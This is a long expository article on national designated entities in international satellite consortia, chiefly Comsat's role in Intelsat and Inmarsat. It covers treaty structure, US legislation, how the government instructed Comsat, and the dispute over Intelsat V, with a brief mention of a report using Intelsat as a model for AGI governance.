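# National representation in international technology consortia under government control

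## What is a national representative in an international technology consortium?

From 1964 the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, cast the votes of the United States in Intelsat, the body that owned the world's commercial communications satellites. Intelsat began as a partnership and later became a full international organisation. Comsat had shareholders and was run for profit, while many other members were post offices, ministries or state telephone companies.

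A consortium, such as Intelsat, is a body that several states, or organisations they appoint, set up to own or run a shared technical system. A country takes part through its seat, which is the right to sit and vote on the governing board. Its government can fill the seat with its own officials or appoint one organisation, public or private, to take part for the country. That organisation is called the designated entity. Governments have tried versions of this arrangement in satellites, fusion research, X-ray lasers, uranium enrichment and space stations. Comsat is the best documented case, and it has recently attracted new interest. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, proposes early Intelsat as one model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as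 the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

### A short chronology

In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, and President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. In May, Forethought recounts, he went before Congress and committed the country to a moon landing and a global satellite communications system. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, which authorised the creation of Comsat. In August 1964 governments opened two linked agreements for signature in Washington, both explicitly interim, and Intelsat began work under them. Its first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965. By 1969 the system reached every continent, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing.

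The interim agreements were reached quickly and favoured the United States, in return for a promise to negotiate again. Those talks ran from 1969 to 1971 and produced the definitive agreements, in force from February 1973. In July 2001 the member governments privatised Intelsat, but the treaty side survived as an intergovernmental body called ITSO. ITSO still has a contract, the Public Services Agreement, with the private company, and its *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) discusses how the two should now relate.

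### Two agreements, one beneath the other

The designated entity exists because the founders wrote two agreements. The first is a treaty between states, and the states bound by it are called Parties. The second is the operating agreement, a commercial and financial contract under the treaty, called the Special Agreement in 1964. Those who sign it are called Signatories, and they contribute capital and vote. Under Article II of the treaty, each Party either signed the operating agreement itself or designated "a communications entity, public or private" to sign it (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966).

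Governments made different choices. Of the nineteen countries on the original list, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the Vatican City named themselves. Britain named its Postmaster General, Austria a federal ministry, West Germany the federal post office and Japan a company, Kokusai Denshin Denwa. The United States named Comsat, which took on 61 per cent of the costs. Italy had not yet decided. Later entrants had the same option. The Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964), a Philippine copy of the treaty, lists two entries into force on 30 November 1966, one for the Philippines and one for the Philippine Communications Satellite Corporation.

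Several clauses linked the treaty to the lower agreement. The treaty had no effect for a government until that government or its entity had signed the lower agreement. If a Party withdrew from the treaty, its Signatory was automatically withdrawn too. A Signatory, which could be a company, lost its rights if a payment was three months late. If it still had not paid three months after that, the committee that ran the system could deem the Party to have withdrawn from the treaty.

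The interim agreements gave the governments that were Parties to them no organ of their own. The committee, made up of the Signatories' representatives, chose the satellites, approved the budgets and set the charges. The Parties could join, leave and negotiate the permanent treaty. They had secured a promise that this treaty would give all of them "an opportunity of contributing to the determination of general policy". The treaty, the INTELSAT agreement (1971), fulfilled that promise and divided the work among four organs.

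| Organ | Who sits in it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Every member state | Amendments to the treaty; formal relations with states and international organisations; specialised uses of the satellites; complaints from Parties |
| Meeting of Signatories | Every Signatory | Amendments to the operating agreement; increases in the capital ceiling; general rules on earth stations, capacity and charges |
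| Board of Governors | Governors for the larger Signatories and for groups of smaller ones | Satellite programmes, procurement contracts, budgets and the actual rates of charge |
| Executive organ | The Director General and staff | Daily management, under the Board's directives |

The Assembly was nominally the principal organ, but it could not order the Board to buy a different satellite. It could form views and make recommendations on general policy, and the Board had to give these "due and proper consideration" and report what it had done about them, with reasons. No organ could interfere with another's powers. Governments therefore kept the questions that concerned them as sovereign states, while the bodies that had paid for the satellites decided which ones to order.

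The two were separated partly because of money and partly because of who had the equipment and the customers. The founders put the initial cost at $200 million, for a business that did not yet exist. Gleason (1997), in *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform*, told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the Commerce Department that the design reflected a need to spread the financial risk. Wear (1995), then Intelsat's general counsel, writes in *INTELSAT* that for much of the organisation's history a Signatory was usually the only provider of telecommunications in its territory. That provider would have to connect the satellites to the telephone network, so it was the obvious body to help pay for them.

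A contract among telephone companies could have covered the money and equipment, but some governments would not accept a contract alone. The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) quotes a telegram from Paris reporting that France "could not and would not treat communications satellite problems as solely telecommunications affairs". The consortium therefore needed a treaty as well. The Americans had chosen private enterprise, while much of Europe ran its telephones through the state, so Article II left relations between a Party and its entity to domestic law. That provision may have done as much as anything to make the bargain possible, since no country had to reorganise its telephone service, or approve of anyone else's, to join.

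### What the designated entity does

A designated entity in the full sense represents its state in the consortium, invests, and uses the system or helps to run it.

The OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996), a set of papers for competition officials from the richer countries, describes Intelsat's Signatories as the organisation's managers, investors and main customers, historically accounting for more than 90 per cent of its usage. They were also generally the only firms entitled to resell Intelsat's capacity in their home countries. Wear put the usual return on a Signatory's capital at 14 per cent or more.

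These tasks were linked because a Signatory's use of the satellites determined its investment share (its part of the capital), which largely determined its voting strength on the Board. A telephone company with heavy satellite traffic therefore paid more and had more voting strength.

Unlike any other Signatory, Comsat also managed the whole system. It drew up the budgets, recommended the satellites and placed the contracts, subject to the committee, where it also had by far the largest vote. *Abbott Washburn*, an oral history interview from the COMSAT History Project, describes early Intelsat as "very much a creature of the United States". The definitive agreements took the management away from Comsat, with a transition that lasted until 1979, and left it as the American Signatory. A country can therefore have a designated entity that does not manage the system.

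Some organisations did only one of the tasks. Governments outside Intelsat could name a "duly authorized telecommunications entity", which used the satellites but could not invest in them. From 1993 Signatories could let other firms in their countries invest. By the end of 1994 the British company Cable & Wireless held 3.66 per cent, a considerable stake, but it did not represent Britain.

### Delegations, regulators and business partners

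Diplomats, not Comsat, led the American side when governments settled the treaty. G. Griffith Johnson, an Assistant Secretary of State, headed the American delegation to the Washington conference of July 1964, according to a note printed with President Johnson's *Statement by the President on the Agreements* (1964). A delegation presents its government's position and disbands when the talks end, and its members have no money of their own at stake. Comsat stayed on for years, and a vote on a satellite or a tariff affected its own accounts.

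A national regulator oversees the representative from outside the consortium. In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the U.S. Congress made Comsat a common carrier, a business with a legal duty to serve the public on fair terms, and put it under the Federal Communications Commission. The Commission licensed ground stations, approved the technical characteristics of the satellites and controlled Comsat's later share issues, but it owned no part of Intelsat and had no seat there. Other countries did not always separate the operator from its regulator so clearly. Where the Signatory was itself a ministry, as in Austria, the same people could be both operator and supervisor.

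A national representative is harder to distinguish from an ordinary partner in a joint venture. American delegates classed the interim Intelsat as a joint venture in a legal paper from February 1969, included in INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Signatories did share costs, property and returns, as partners do. But an ordinary partner chooses its venture and can usually negotiate its way out, whereas Comsat held the American seat because the government gave it to Comsat. The 1964 treaty had a procedure for a Party to withdraw, but none for a Signatory to do so by its own choice. A Signatory could not sell its place either. A transfer needed a request from the Party and the committee's approval, and it moved the rights of the state and its entity together, to another state and that state's entity. Congress had also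 told the President to supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments and keep them consistent with American foreign policy, a condition business partners don't commonly accept.

### An operator that pays its way and takes orders

A state that appoints a designated entity wants an operator that knows the technology, can pay its share for decades and votes as foreign policy requires. A ministry should find it easy to vote that way. A company may know the technology better and be better able to pay, but it stays solvent partly by declining work that loses money, and foreign policy often requires such work.

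In the American case, the strain was visible before Comsat issued its stock. Under the 1962 Act, the company would negotiate with foreign bodies itself, while keeping the State Department informed and receiving its advice. According to an interview in the COMSAT History Project, this left the active role with the company and worried several members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, including Senator Gore, and they took part in a weeks-long filibuster against the bill.

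At a meeting in Rome in February 1964, the European governments proposed to send one group to the United States to negotiate for all of them, and the Americans agreed. Comsat then decided it would rather deal with countries one at a time, so Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote to the Europeans with an alternative that Comsat had approved. They rejected it with some irritation. Chayes described the department's position that March in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. He wrote that if the department pressed Comsat to negotiate, it would "bear the onus for what comes out of the negotiations", and that the predominant feeling in Congress was that the department should have as little to do with the matter as possible.

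Two months later, Chet Holifield, who chaired a House subcommittee on military operations, complained to President Johnson that plans for a defence satellite system had stalled since at least October 1963 while the Pentagon explored sharing Comsat's. The U.S. State Department's *Communication Satellites*, a collection of documents from the period, includes his letter. Holifield feared that the wait would be for nothing. Comsat might decide that military work was unprofitable, or choose a synchronous orbit, which would not meet the military specifications. Its foreign partners might also object, and then the State Department would withhold its approval. Sweden and Austria had reportedly ruled out joining any system with half its capacity reserved for the American military. The Defense Department wanted the shared system, while the State Department had to keep allies content, so even if Comsat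 had been willing to follow the government's wishes, it would have had to work out which department to follow.

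## How does a state choose and appoint its single entity?

The treaties leave the choice almost entirely to each government. Under Article II(b) of the 1971 INTELSAT agreement, a state either signs the operating agreement itself or designates a public or private entity to sign, as it could under the 1964 rules. The article sets no test of size or solvency and gives the other members no veto, so a government can appoint a ministry, an old telephone monopoly or a newly formed company. However, Article XX(d) also kept the earlier rule that the treaty doesn't bind a state until the state or its designated entity has signed the operating agreement.

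Inmarsat, an organisation that began work in 1979 to give ships satellite links and later served aircraft too, has nearly the same clause in its founding treaty, the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976). Article 2(3) specifies a "competent entity, public or private", and adds that the entity must be subject to the jurisdiction of the state that appoints it. This matters because a government can hardly answer for a body over which its courts and ministers have no authority.

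A domestic dispute over whom to appoint could also delay other countries. The Convention would lapse unless states with 95 per cent of the initial investment shares joined within thirty-six months of its opening for signature. No state could join before it or its entity had signed the operating agreement. Any country with more than 5 per cent could therefore hold up the whole organisation until it decided who would sign.

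### What a government owes for the entity it appoints

Intelsat's Article II(b) has only one sentence on relations between a state and its entity, which leaves them to domestic law. Inmarsat's Article 4, in the text as amended in 1985, sets the same rule and adds duties. It applies only where the state has designated an entity. A state that signs for itself is the Signatory and has all a Signatory's debts.

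Paragraph (a) leaves it to domestic law, including national statutes and company law, whether a minister can dismiss the entity's chairman or make the entity vote for a satellite that will lose money. Two representatives on the same governing council may therefore be under very different degrees of government control, and the other members have no standing to complain about the difference.

Under paragraph (b), the state must give the entity "such guidance and instructions as are appropriate and consistent with its domestic law". The purpose of this duty is to make the Signatory meet its responsibilities, not to make it serve the government's foreign policy. Paragraph (b) also gives the government no new power under domestic law. If national law gives ministers no authority over a private company, the state needs a separate statute to give it orders.

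Under paragraph (c), the state is not liable for obligations arising from the operating agreement, so Inmarsat cannot bill the state for what the entity fails to pay. But the state must ensure that the entity's work within the organisation does not breach the state's own commitments under the Convention or related agreements. Article 22 also protects states from liability for the organisation's own debts, except for claims that outsiders can bring under other treaties.

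Paragraph (d) covers withdrawal and refers to Articles 29 and 30. An entity cannot withdraw on its own. Its government must give the notice, which counts as the government's consent, and the entity loses its vote on the day the notice arrives. The government then has three months to appoint a successor, become the Signatory itself or withdraw. If it does nothing, its membership ends.

These later articles limit the protection in paragraph (c), which is complete only for a government that is prepared to give up its membership. If a company's capital payment is four months late, the company's rights lapse automatically, and after three more months the Council may end its membership. The government owes none of the money, but to remain a member it must again find a successor or step in itself within three months, and whoever takes over must assume the outstanding obligations. If no other company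 will do that, the government must either pay them from its treasury or leave.

The 1964 terms were harsher, since a country could lose its place in Intelsat if its company defaulted. By 1971 the Signatories could expel the defaulting company alone and leave the country free to send another. Both treaties also let a government replace its entity at any time and for any reason, provided the new one takes on the old one's obligations and signs (Article XVI(f) in Intelsat's treaty). A country could use this provision to move its seat from a ministry to a company, or back again, without amending the treaty.

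### The American argument over ownership

Most governments had one obvious candidate to appoint as their single entity. The United States had several telephone and telegraph companies and a space agency to consider, and there was a major political dispute over who should own the satellites.

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which owned almost all the international telephone business originating in the United States, was the first to propose a plan. According to Forethought, AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission in the summer of 1960 that it meant to develop a global satellite system. The satellites would fly at medium altitude, which was a better developed technique than synchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the turning earth. AT&T could probably have started an international service sooner than anyone else. But most telephone traffic ran between America and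 Europe, the ground stations for such satellites were expensive, and officials doubted that the system would reach the poorer countries where the US government wanted influence.

Edward Welsh ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, a small group of senior officials under the Vice President. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984), he recalled that the budget Kennedy inherited had no money for communications satellite research. A private company was to spend $10 million on it instead, and it was fairly clear that the company would be AT&T. In March 1961 Welsh recommended that the government provide the $10 million itself. In June Kennedy asked for proposals on "the nature and diversity of ownership and operation".

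According to Forethought, the departments then disagreed over whether ownership should be public or private. Defense wanted private ownership because it thought public ownership would require legislation, which would take too long. State wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments, and because it thought public ownership would look better abroad. Justice also wanted public ownership because it was concerned about monopoly.

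Welsh, who chaired the meetings of agency officials, remembered less of a fight. He said there had been considerable discussion of ownership but no real argument over the policy statement. Once he had a draft bill for a private corporation, Defense and State were "quite satisfied" and Justice "particularly pleased". The dissenters he remembered were NASA and the Commission, which wanted private ownership limited to the common carriers. The accounts may describe different months of the same year. Welsh was also recalling his own bill twenty-three years later, and his memory that it passed Congress with no political quarrel at all is hard to reconcile with the filibuster. Forethought's version of the early positions is at least plausible, but it is only a few lines long, and any claim about the departments' motives needs some caution.

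The Commission's chairman, Newton Minow, presented its case to a House committee in July 1961, and the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Communications Satellites* (1962) prints his statement. He argued that a satellite link was "another means of long-distance communication" that would supplement existing transoceanic cables and radio circuits. Regulated private companies had owned those through every change of technique since the telegraph cable, and the Commission saw no reason to treat satellites differently. On this view, it was natural for the companies that owned the cables to own the satellites too. In practice this would have favoured AT&T. In a memorandum signed that February, the Commission and NASA had acknowledged that a single company provided most overseas telephone service.

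Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, accepted private ownership but rejected the rest of the argument. He wrote that the satellite system was "by nature a government-created monopoly" and that the federal government had developed it, so other investors had as much right to a part of it as the carriers. He conceded that if carriers could add their satellite shares to their rate base, the invested capital on which a regulator lets a telephone company earn a return, they could spread the cost of the unprofitable early years over a large existing business and keep satellite charges down. The bill therefore offered them a special class of stock, which counted towards the rate base but had no votes and paid no dividends.

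Government ownership was no longer under serious consideration by then. Welsh believed that private firms should do whatever they could and would do in the public interest, and was sure that Congress would have refused a government corporation. Senator Morse of Oregon argued for one anyway. Welsh said Morse accepted that a private monopoly could run the system but had considerable doubt that it would do so for the public's benefit. Senator Kerr, by contrast, introduced a bill that would have allowed only carriers to own the company, with the most stock going to those with the most business. The bill found little support. Welsh remembered the price as a million dollars a share.

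### What Congress settled on

The final Act differs from the President's bill in several places. The second volume of hearings from the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce prints the bill as introduced, so readers can compare the two.

| | Administration's bill, February 1962 | Act, August 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers' shares | Special non-voting stock, plus ordinary stock on the same terms as anyone | Voting stock, up to half of the total |
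| Largest holding | 15 per cent of authorised voting stock and 25 per cent of the amount outstanding | 10 per cent for any holder who is not a carrier |
| First price of a share | At least $1,000 | At most $100 |
| Board | Nine to thirteen directors, all elected by holders of voting stock | Fifteen directors, three of them appointed by the President |
| President's view into the company | Officials with access to its files and the right to attend board meetings | The three directors |

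The proposed share price depended on who the sponsors thought should take the risk. Welsh had wanted a high price to keep people of small means out of a speculative investment, while President Kennedy wanted a low one so that many people could buy. According to Welsh, Kennedy lowered the price before the bill went to Congress, but the bill as introduced still had the $1,000 minimum.

The President appointed three of the company's directors because Kerr insisted on it. Kerr had earlier objected, almost shouting, to having the head of the company report to the White House, because he wanted no spies in the company. Welsh testified against the presidential directors because he thought they would leave people unsure whether the company was private, and he never worked out why Kerr wanted them. The change altered the President's position, because an official sent to read the files would have worked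 for him alone, whereas a presidential director had a vote but also had to act as a director of a company with other shareholders.

Section 102(c) of the Act required the United States to participate through "a private corporation, subject to appropriate governmental regulation". In section 301, the U.S. Congress made the corporation for-profit, declared that it would not be a government agency, and reserved the right to change or repeal the law at any time. The President appointed the incorporators with the Senate's consent, and they served as the first board. They also needed his approval before filing the articles of incorporation. The government therefore had the most influence at the start, before the corporation had shareholders who could object.

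Under section 303, the carriers elected six directors and the other stockholders elected six. The President appointed three more, with the Senate's consent, for three-year terms. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could choose at most a fifth of the board. The President's directors could decide a vote when the carriers and the public shareholders split evenly, but they could not block a decision on which those two groups agreed. The government therefore could not rely on the board to make Comsat vote as it wished.

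Section 304 reserved half of every share issue for carriers that the Commission had approved. Once the first issue was complete, these carriers together could hold no more than 50 per cent of the shares. Foreign holders could own no more than a fifth of the stock not held by carriers. Carriers could no longer count voting stock in their rate base, but they could count bonds and other non-voting securities. The Commission could also order one carrier to sell shares to another at a fair price. These limits answered Kennedy's objection to ownership by a few companies. The carriers still fared better than under his bill, which had set aside non-voting stock for them, because the half that Congress reserved carried votes.

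Kennedy told the incorporators to make the widest possible private ownership their main concern when selling the stock. The sale in June 1964 raised $200 million. In *Remarks to Members of the Communications Satellite Corporation Board* that August, Johnson (1964) congratulated the directors on having 130,000 stockholders. Comsat could now pay its share without asking Congress for an annual appropriation, an advantage few ministries have.

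When the Act was passed, there was no consortium for Comsat to join. In *Remarks Upon Signing the Communications Satellite Act*, Kennedy (1962) said that the company would "establish and operate the United States portion" of the system. The company's own history, *COMSAT at 15*, describes the Act as authorising a private company "to represent the United States". Comsat did come to represent the country, but the government formally appointed it to Intelsat only in 1964, when it added Comsat to the list of Signatories.

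The Inmarsat treaty and Comsat both already existed when the U.S. Congress chose the American entity. The *International Maritime Satellite Telecommunications Act* (1978) designates Comsat in section 503 as "the sole operating entity of the United States" and authorises it to sign the operating agreement. Section 503(d) makes the company responsible for the financial obligations of membership and the sole American representative in Inmarsat's managing body. The Act also lets the President give Comsat instructions. The House passed its version in May 1978, and the President signed the final one on 1 November, less than a year before the Convention's deadline. The Convention entered into force the following July.

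### Ministries, post offices and companies

Other governments could usually appoint whoever already ran their international telephone service. The list attached to Intelsat's 1964 agreement shows four kinds of choice, which would have had different consequences under a clause like Inmarsat's Article 4.

| Who signed | Example from 1964 | Who owes the capital, and who can give orders |
|---|---|---|
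| The state itself | France | The state owes it directly, and Article 4 would not apply |
| A minister or ministry | Britain's Postmaster General; an Austrian federal ministry | The money is public whatever the treaty provides, and orders pass within the government |
| A state post office | West Germany's federal post office | The post office owes it, and its own statute decides how far ministers can direct it |
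| A company | Japan's Kokusai Denshin Denwa; Comsat | The company owes it, and the government needs a legal power to direct it |

Options further down the table protect the treasury better but require the government to do more to keep control. A government therefore has little reason to appoint a company if it cares mainly about control, but good reason to if it cares mainly about keeping the cost off its own accounts and can find a company with enough customers. The United States wanted both control and protection for its treasury, and it needed a long statute to get them.

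### Why only one?

Both treaties use "entity" in the singular, and there are good practical reasons for this. A consortium buying satellites has to know whom to bill and whose rights to suspend if the money does not arrive. If two companies shared a country's place and one of them failed, the other would have to cover the debt or lose its own rights. The government would also find it harder to give instructions, since two companies with different customers will want different satellites, and their representatives could cancel out each other's votes. Inmarsat also limits the votes that a representative can normally cast for one Signatory to a quarter of the total. A country that could appoint several Signatories might divide its share among them to get round the limit.

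The objection to appointing a single entity is that it creates a legal monopoly. The appointed company helps to set the charges and technical rules for every other firm in its country that needs the satellites. It may also compete with those firms, and rivals eventually challenged Comsat's position under the antitrust laws. Neither designation clause requires a government to hold a competition for the seat or to reopen the choice after a number of years. Congress could have required either by statute, but in 1978 it gave Comsat a second seat instead.

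Governments mostly responded by letting other companies into the business connected with the seat. The 1962 Act gave all authorised users access to the satellites without discrimination, and allowed either Comsat or the carriers to own ground stations. The Inmarsat law required Comsat to connect its stations to carriers in which it had no stake, and let the Commission license other station owners when that would improve the service. Intelsat went further in 1993, when it let firms other than Signatories invest. Britain gave a second company, Cable & Wireless, a role in Inmarsat. The company handled Hong Kong's routine business with the organisation, and its staff attended Council meetings as part of the British Signatory's team to look after the territory's interests.

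These measures let other firms use the satellites, and in some cases invest in them, without a vote of their own. How much the lack of a vote mattered depended on the pricing rules. Intelsat's treaty required the same rate for every user of a given type of service, so a firm without a seat paid no more for capacity than a Signatory did. Inmarsat's Article 19 guaranteed equal rates among Signatories but allowed the Council, which consisted of Signatories' representatives, to set different rates for everyone else.

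## How does a government tell its entity what to say and how to vote?

A government that has appointed a company needs a power in domestic law to instruct it on what to say or how to vote in the consortium. In the United States, a few sections of the 1962 Act gave the government this power, and three agencies agreed on the procedure for giving instructions in 1966.

*Greater Coordination and a More Effective Policy Needed for International Telecommunications Facilities* (Staats, 1978) describes in detail how this worked. Elmer Staats headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A House subcommittee asked him for the report and asked him not to wait for the agencies' written comments, so much of his evidence is what unnamed officials told his staff. The officials openly disagreed with one another, which is some reassurance that they weren't all repeating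 an agreed version.

### Supervision, advice and the courts

Section 201(a)(4) of the 1962 Act is the main source of the President's authority. The U.S. Congress told the President to exercise "such supervision" over Comsat's relationships with foreign governments and international bodies as would keep them consistent with the national interest and foreign policy. That wording easily covers a vote in Intelsat. But Congress did not use the word "instruct" or explain what would happen if Comsat disagreed with the President. An official in the Office of Telecommunications Policy (OTP), which developed telecommunications policy for the executive branch, told Staats's staff that the President had no explicit statutory authority to issue instructions to Comsat.

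Section 402 was milder. It required Comsat to notify the State Department when it began business negotiations with a foreign body, and the department then had to advise it of "relevant foreign policy considerations", but Comsat did not have to follow the advice. According to a State Department official, Comsat tended to call its instructions "advice" too. That term had some basis in section 402.

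Under Section 403, the Attorney General could ask a federal district court for an order against Comsat if the company acted against the purposes of the Act, broke any of its provisions, neglected its duties under it, or threatened to do any of these. Disobeying an instruction is not on the list, so the Attorney General would have had to argue that it amounted to one of the listed faults. The Act's stated purposes were broad enough to help either side. Congress wanted a system responsive to "national objectives", but it also wanted one "as expeditiously as practicable", and Comsat could have quoted that phrase to defend voting for new satellites after being told to wait. The government could sue over a threatened vote, but it might have only a few weeks to do so, and an American judge could hardly undo a decision that an international board had already taken.

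The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had powers that did not pass through the President. Under section 201(c), it blocked substantial additions to the system that the public interest did not require and ordered those that the public interest did require. Comsat was also a common carrier, so under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 the Commission had to certify that a new facility was necessary before Comsat could build or acquire it. Unlike the State Department, the Commission could therefore refuse Comsat a licence.

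President Johnson delegated his share of these powers in an executive order of 4 January 1965. According to The IT Law Wiki's *Executive Order 11191*, the order assigned supervision of Comsat's foreign relationships to the Secretary of State, and coordination of the government's telecommunications agencies to the office that later became OTP. In 1965 the head of that office was called the Director of Telecommunications Management. The order did not affect the Commission's powers under section 201(c), because the President could delegate only his own powers.

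### The procedure of 1966

On 26 July 1966 the State Department sent the other two agencies a statement of procedures for instructing Comsat, and they approved it in August. Staats prints the text in full. In it, the agencies acknowledged that Comsat had several roles and limited the procedures to its role as the American representative and a member of the consortium. They wrote that this role was similar in some respects to that of other American delegates to international bodies, and that the government should supervise it essentially by giving instructions on matters where the government had a statutory or foreign policy interest.

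The steps were as follows.

1. Comsat sends the proposed agenda to all three agencies at least four weeks before the committee is to consider the items on it.
2. Each agency reviews the agenda and tells the State Department which items need an instruction.
3. The department tells Comsat to take no action on those items until it receives one, and Comsat supplies the relevant documents.
4. Where an item needs the Commission's consideration, the Commission reaches its decision, ordinarily in private, and asks the department to issue appropriate instructions. It may hold a public hearing instead, after consulting the other two agencies.
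5. On other matters, each agency gives the department its view.
6. The department issues the instruction, "taking into account the respective agency determinations".

The third step gave the government most of its control over Comsat. Once an agency had flagged an item, Comsat could not treat a slow reply from the government as permission to act on it. If no agency flagged an item, Comsat could vote as it liked, so the agencies had to recognise future problems from the titles of agenda items.

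The agencies tried to reduce that risk by asking for earlier warning on important matters. Comsat was to tell them what position it wanted to take well before the matter reached an agenda, while they still had time to consult. It also had to give the Commission enough data for the resulting instruction to leave some room for bargaining, since a delegate who has to ask Washington about every minor amendment is not much use in a negotiation.

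By 1978 the agencies and Comsat discussed instructions more than the text suggests. Officials from the three agencies read the agenda and then met Comsat to discuss the American position. If they thought an instruction necessary, the State Department drafted it as a letter and telephoned Comsat to go over the wording. If Comsat objected, the department might go back to the other agencies for changes. They all met again after the board meeting to hear what had happened. Comsat could therefore object to instructions before they were final, which no doubt prevented some unworkable ones but also gave the company a chance to soften those it disliked.

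### Who had the last word?

The State Department and the Commission were already arguing before 1966 over which of them could decide what Comsat should do about new satellites. The department held that section 201(a) gave the final decision on any instruction to the President or his delegate. The Commission replied that Congress had not meant any other part of the government to review the Commission's decisions under section 201(c). It agreed that foreign relations mattered, but proposed to weigh them itself, with the department's advice. It said that if one of these questions came to a public hearing, foreign policy would be subsidiary to the statutory test of the public interest. The department answered that the public interest might itself be subsidiary to the national interest.

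The text supported both sides, because a vote to buy satellites is part of Comsat's relationship with an international body, which the President supervises, and also counts as a substantial addition to the system, which the Commission controls.

Congress did not rank the two authorities, though it came close for one kind of decision. Under section 201(c)(3), if the Secretary of State advised that the national interest called for commercial satellite service to a particular foreign point, the Commission had to begin proceedings at once to require that service. The State Department's precedence was clearer for undersea cables, because the Commission could license a cable landing in the United States only with the department's approval, although department officials could not remember ever having refused.

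The 1966 procedure did not settle the matter. A former Commission official told Staats's staff that the drafters had left it vague on purpose. It is vaguest where the Commission asks the department for "appropriate instructions" and the department then takes the Commission's decision "into account". A lawyer for the Commission could read this to mean that the department only passes on the Commission's decision, while a lawyer for the department could read it as permission to overrule that decision.

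Twelve years later the officials still gave different answers. Those at the Commission and OTP said there was no hierarchy for resolving disagreements. State Department officials said they had ultimate authority, at least on nonregulatory matters. A Comsat official agreed and said that when the company was unsure how to act at an Intelsat board meeting, it looked to the department because Intelsat was an international body.

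*Executive Order 12046* (Carter, 1978) strengthened the department's claim four days before Staats reported. It replaced the 1965 order and made the Secretary of State responsible for "instructing" Comsat as the American representative in Intelsat. It also required Comsat to supply the department with documents and assistance, and the department to give "full consideration" to the Commission's responsibilities. This largely settled the matter within the executive branch. But an executive order cannot take away powers that Congress has given to an independent commission, and the Commission could still refuse Comsat a licence.

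### Intelsat V

The disagreement had its most serious consequences over Intelsat V, a new generation of satellites that the consortium planned during the mid-1970s. The Commission had doubts about Intelsat's planning before the vote on the new satellites. In September 1974 the Board of Governors, which had replaced the interim committee, was about to consider buying more of the existing type, Intelsat IV-A. The Commission wrote to the State Department recommending that it instruct Comsat, and the department did so on 24 September.

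Comsat was to ask the Board for a specific plan to make the fullest use of the IV-A satellites before it bought any more. It was also to ask the Board to agree that nobody could judge the need for Intelsat V without such a plan. The Commission was concerned because telephone companies recover the cost of their facilities from their customers. If Intelsat bought satellites it did not need, American callers would pay for some of the empty capacity.

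In November Comsat got permission to take part in buying the additional IV-A satellites, but Intelsat did little planning. From December the Commission used its authority as Comsat's regulator to require monthly reports on progress towards a plan and on what the use of existing satellites implied for Intelsat V. Comsat later received repeated instructions on the same subject, and the development of Intelsat V went ahead.

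In February 1976 Comsat applied to the Commission under section 214 for authority to take part in building seven Intelsat V satellites. The State Department's instructions to Comsat became firmer as the Board's decision approached. For the May meeting, the department told Comsat to tell the Board that the American government was "seriously concerned" about the apparent inability to carry out an agreed plan, and thought it essential that the Board settle one promptly. For the July meeting, it added a warning that Comsat might not be able to support final approval of Intelsat V until the Board had adopted a plan.

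The Board was due to vote in September. In an instruction approved by the Commission, the State Department told Comsat on 7 September that the government had "no objection" to its supporting the purchase. Because the Commission had still not decided on Comsat's application, the instruction also required Comsat to read the Board a statement that American regulators had not yet made the findings needed to let Comsat invest, and to have the statement added to the record of the meeting.

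Comsat telephoned the next day to object to appending the statement to the record, though it did not mind reading it aloud. (Staats's report dates the call to 8 September 1977, but his own sequence of events puts it in 1976.) An appended statement would go to every Party and Signatory, and Comsat thought it would confuse "the uninitiated" about the American commitment to Intelsat and to the new satellites. The State Department consulted the other two agencies, and they agreed as a compromise that Comsat still had to read the statement but did not have to append it. The Board approved the satellites that month.

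Comsat had a point. The statement meant that the United States supported the purchase but might still forbid its own company to pay for a share of it. This was legally accurate, but it was alarming for the other members, who were about to sign contracts.

The Commission could have avoided this by following its own policy. In April 1974 it had published a procedure under which Comsat would apply as soon as a proposed system was well enough defined, so that the Commission could hear interested parties and decide before the Board voted. Comsat applied about seven months before the September meeting. Commission officials told Staats's staff that they could not decide in time because they lacked information, particularly about Intelsat's planning. One official said that the Commission had made no explicit study before giving its "no objection", although it had done some preliminary work on the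 application.

### Had the Commission given away its decision?

Officials at the State Department and OTP, and a former Commission official who had been responsible for the matter, believed that the Commission had lost its freedom to refuse. The OTP official said, for example, that once the Commission approves an instruction to vote for a satellite, it cannot hold a hearing and bar Comsat from using the satellite or counting it in its rate base. Comsat agreed, and thought that even an instruction that raised no objection committed the Commission to approving Comsat's application.

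Commission officials conceded that they had given up control over the Intelsat V programme and the design of the satellites. But they maintained that they still controlled how Comsat would use the satellites, and that they had not prejudged Comsat's application. The application was still pending in March 1978, more than two years after Comsat had filed it.

The legal question was open, and Staats did not claim to settle it. In practical terms, the Commission's critics seem to me to have had much the stronger case. The Commission could still have refused the licence, but doing so would have prevented the American member from taking part in a purchase it had just voted for with its government's consent.

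The Commission's later planning shows how little choice remained. More than a year after the Board's vote, it adopted a plan for telephone links across the North Atlantic up to 1985 that relied on Intelsat V and left out a new cable that European telephone authorities wanted. Every combination of facilities that the Commission compared made some use of Intelsat V, and its staff counted the full cost of the American portion in each, despite the existing commitment. In the same decision, the Commission wrote that it was not satisfied that Intelsat V, which it had not yet licensed, was necessarily the best satellite system.

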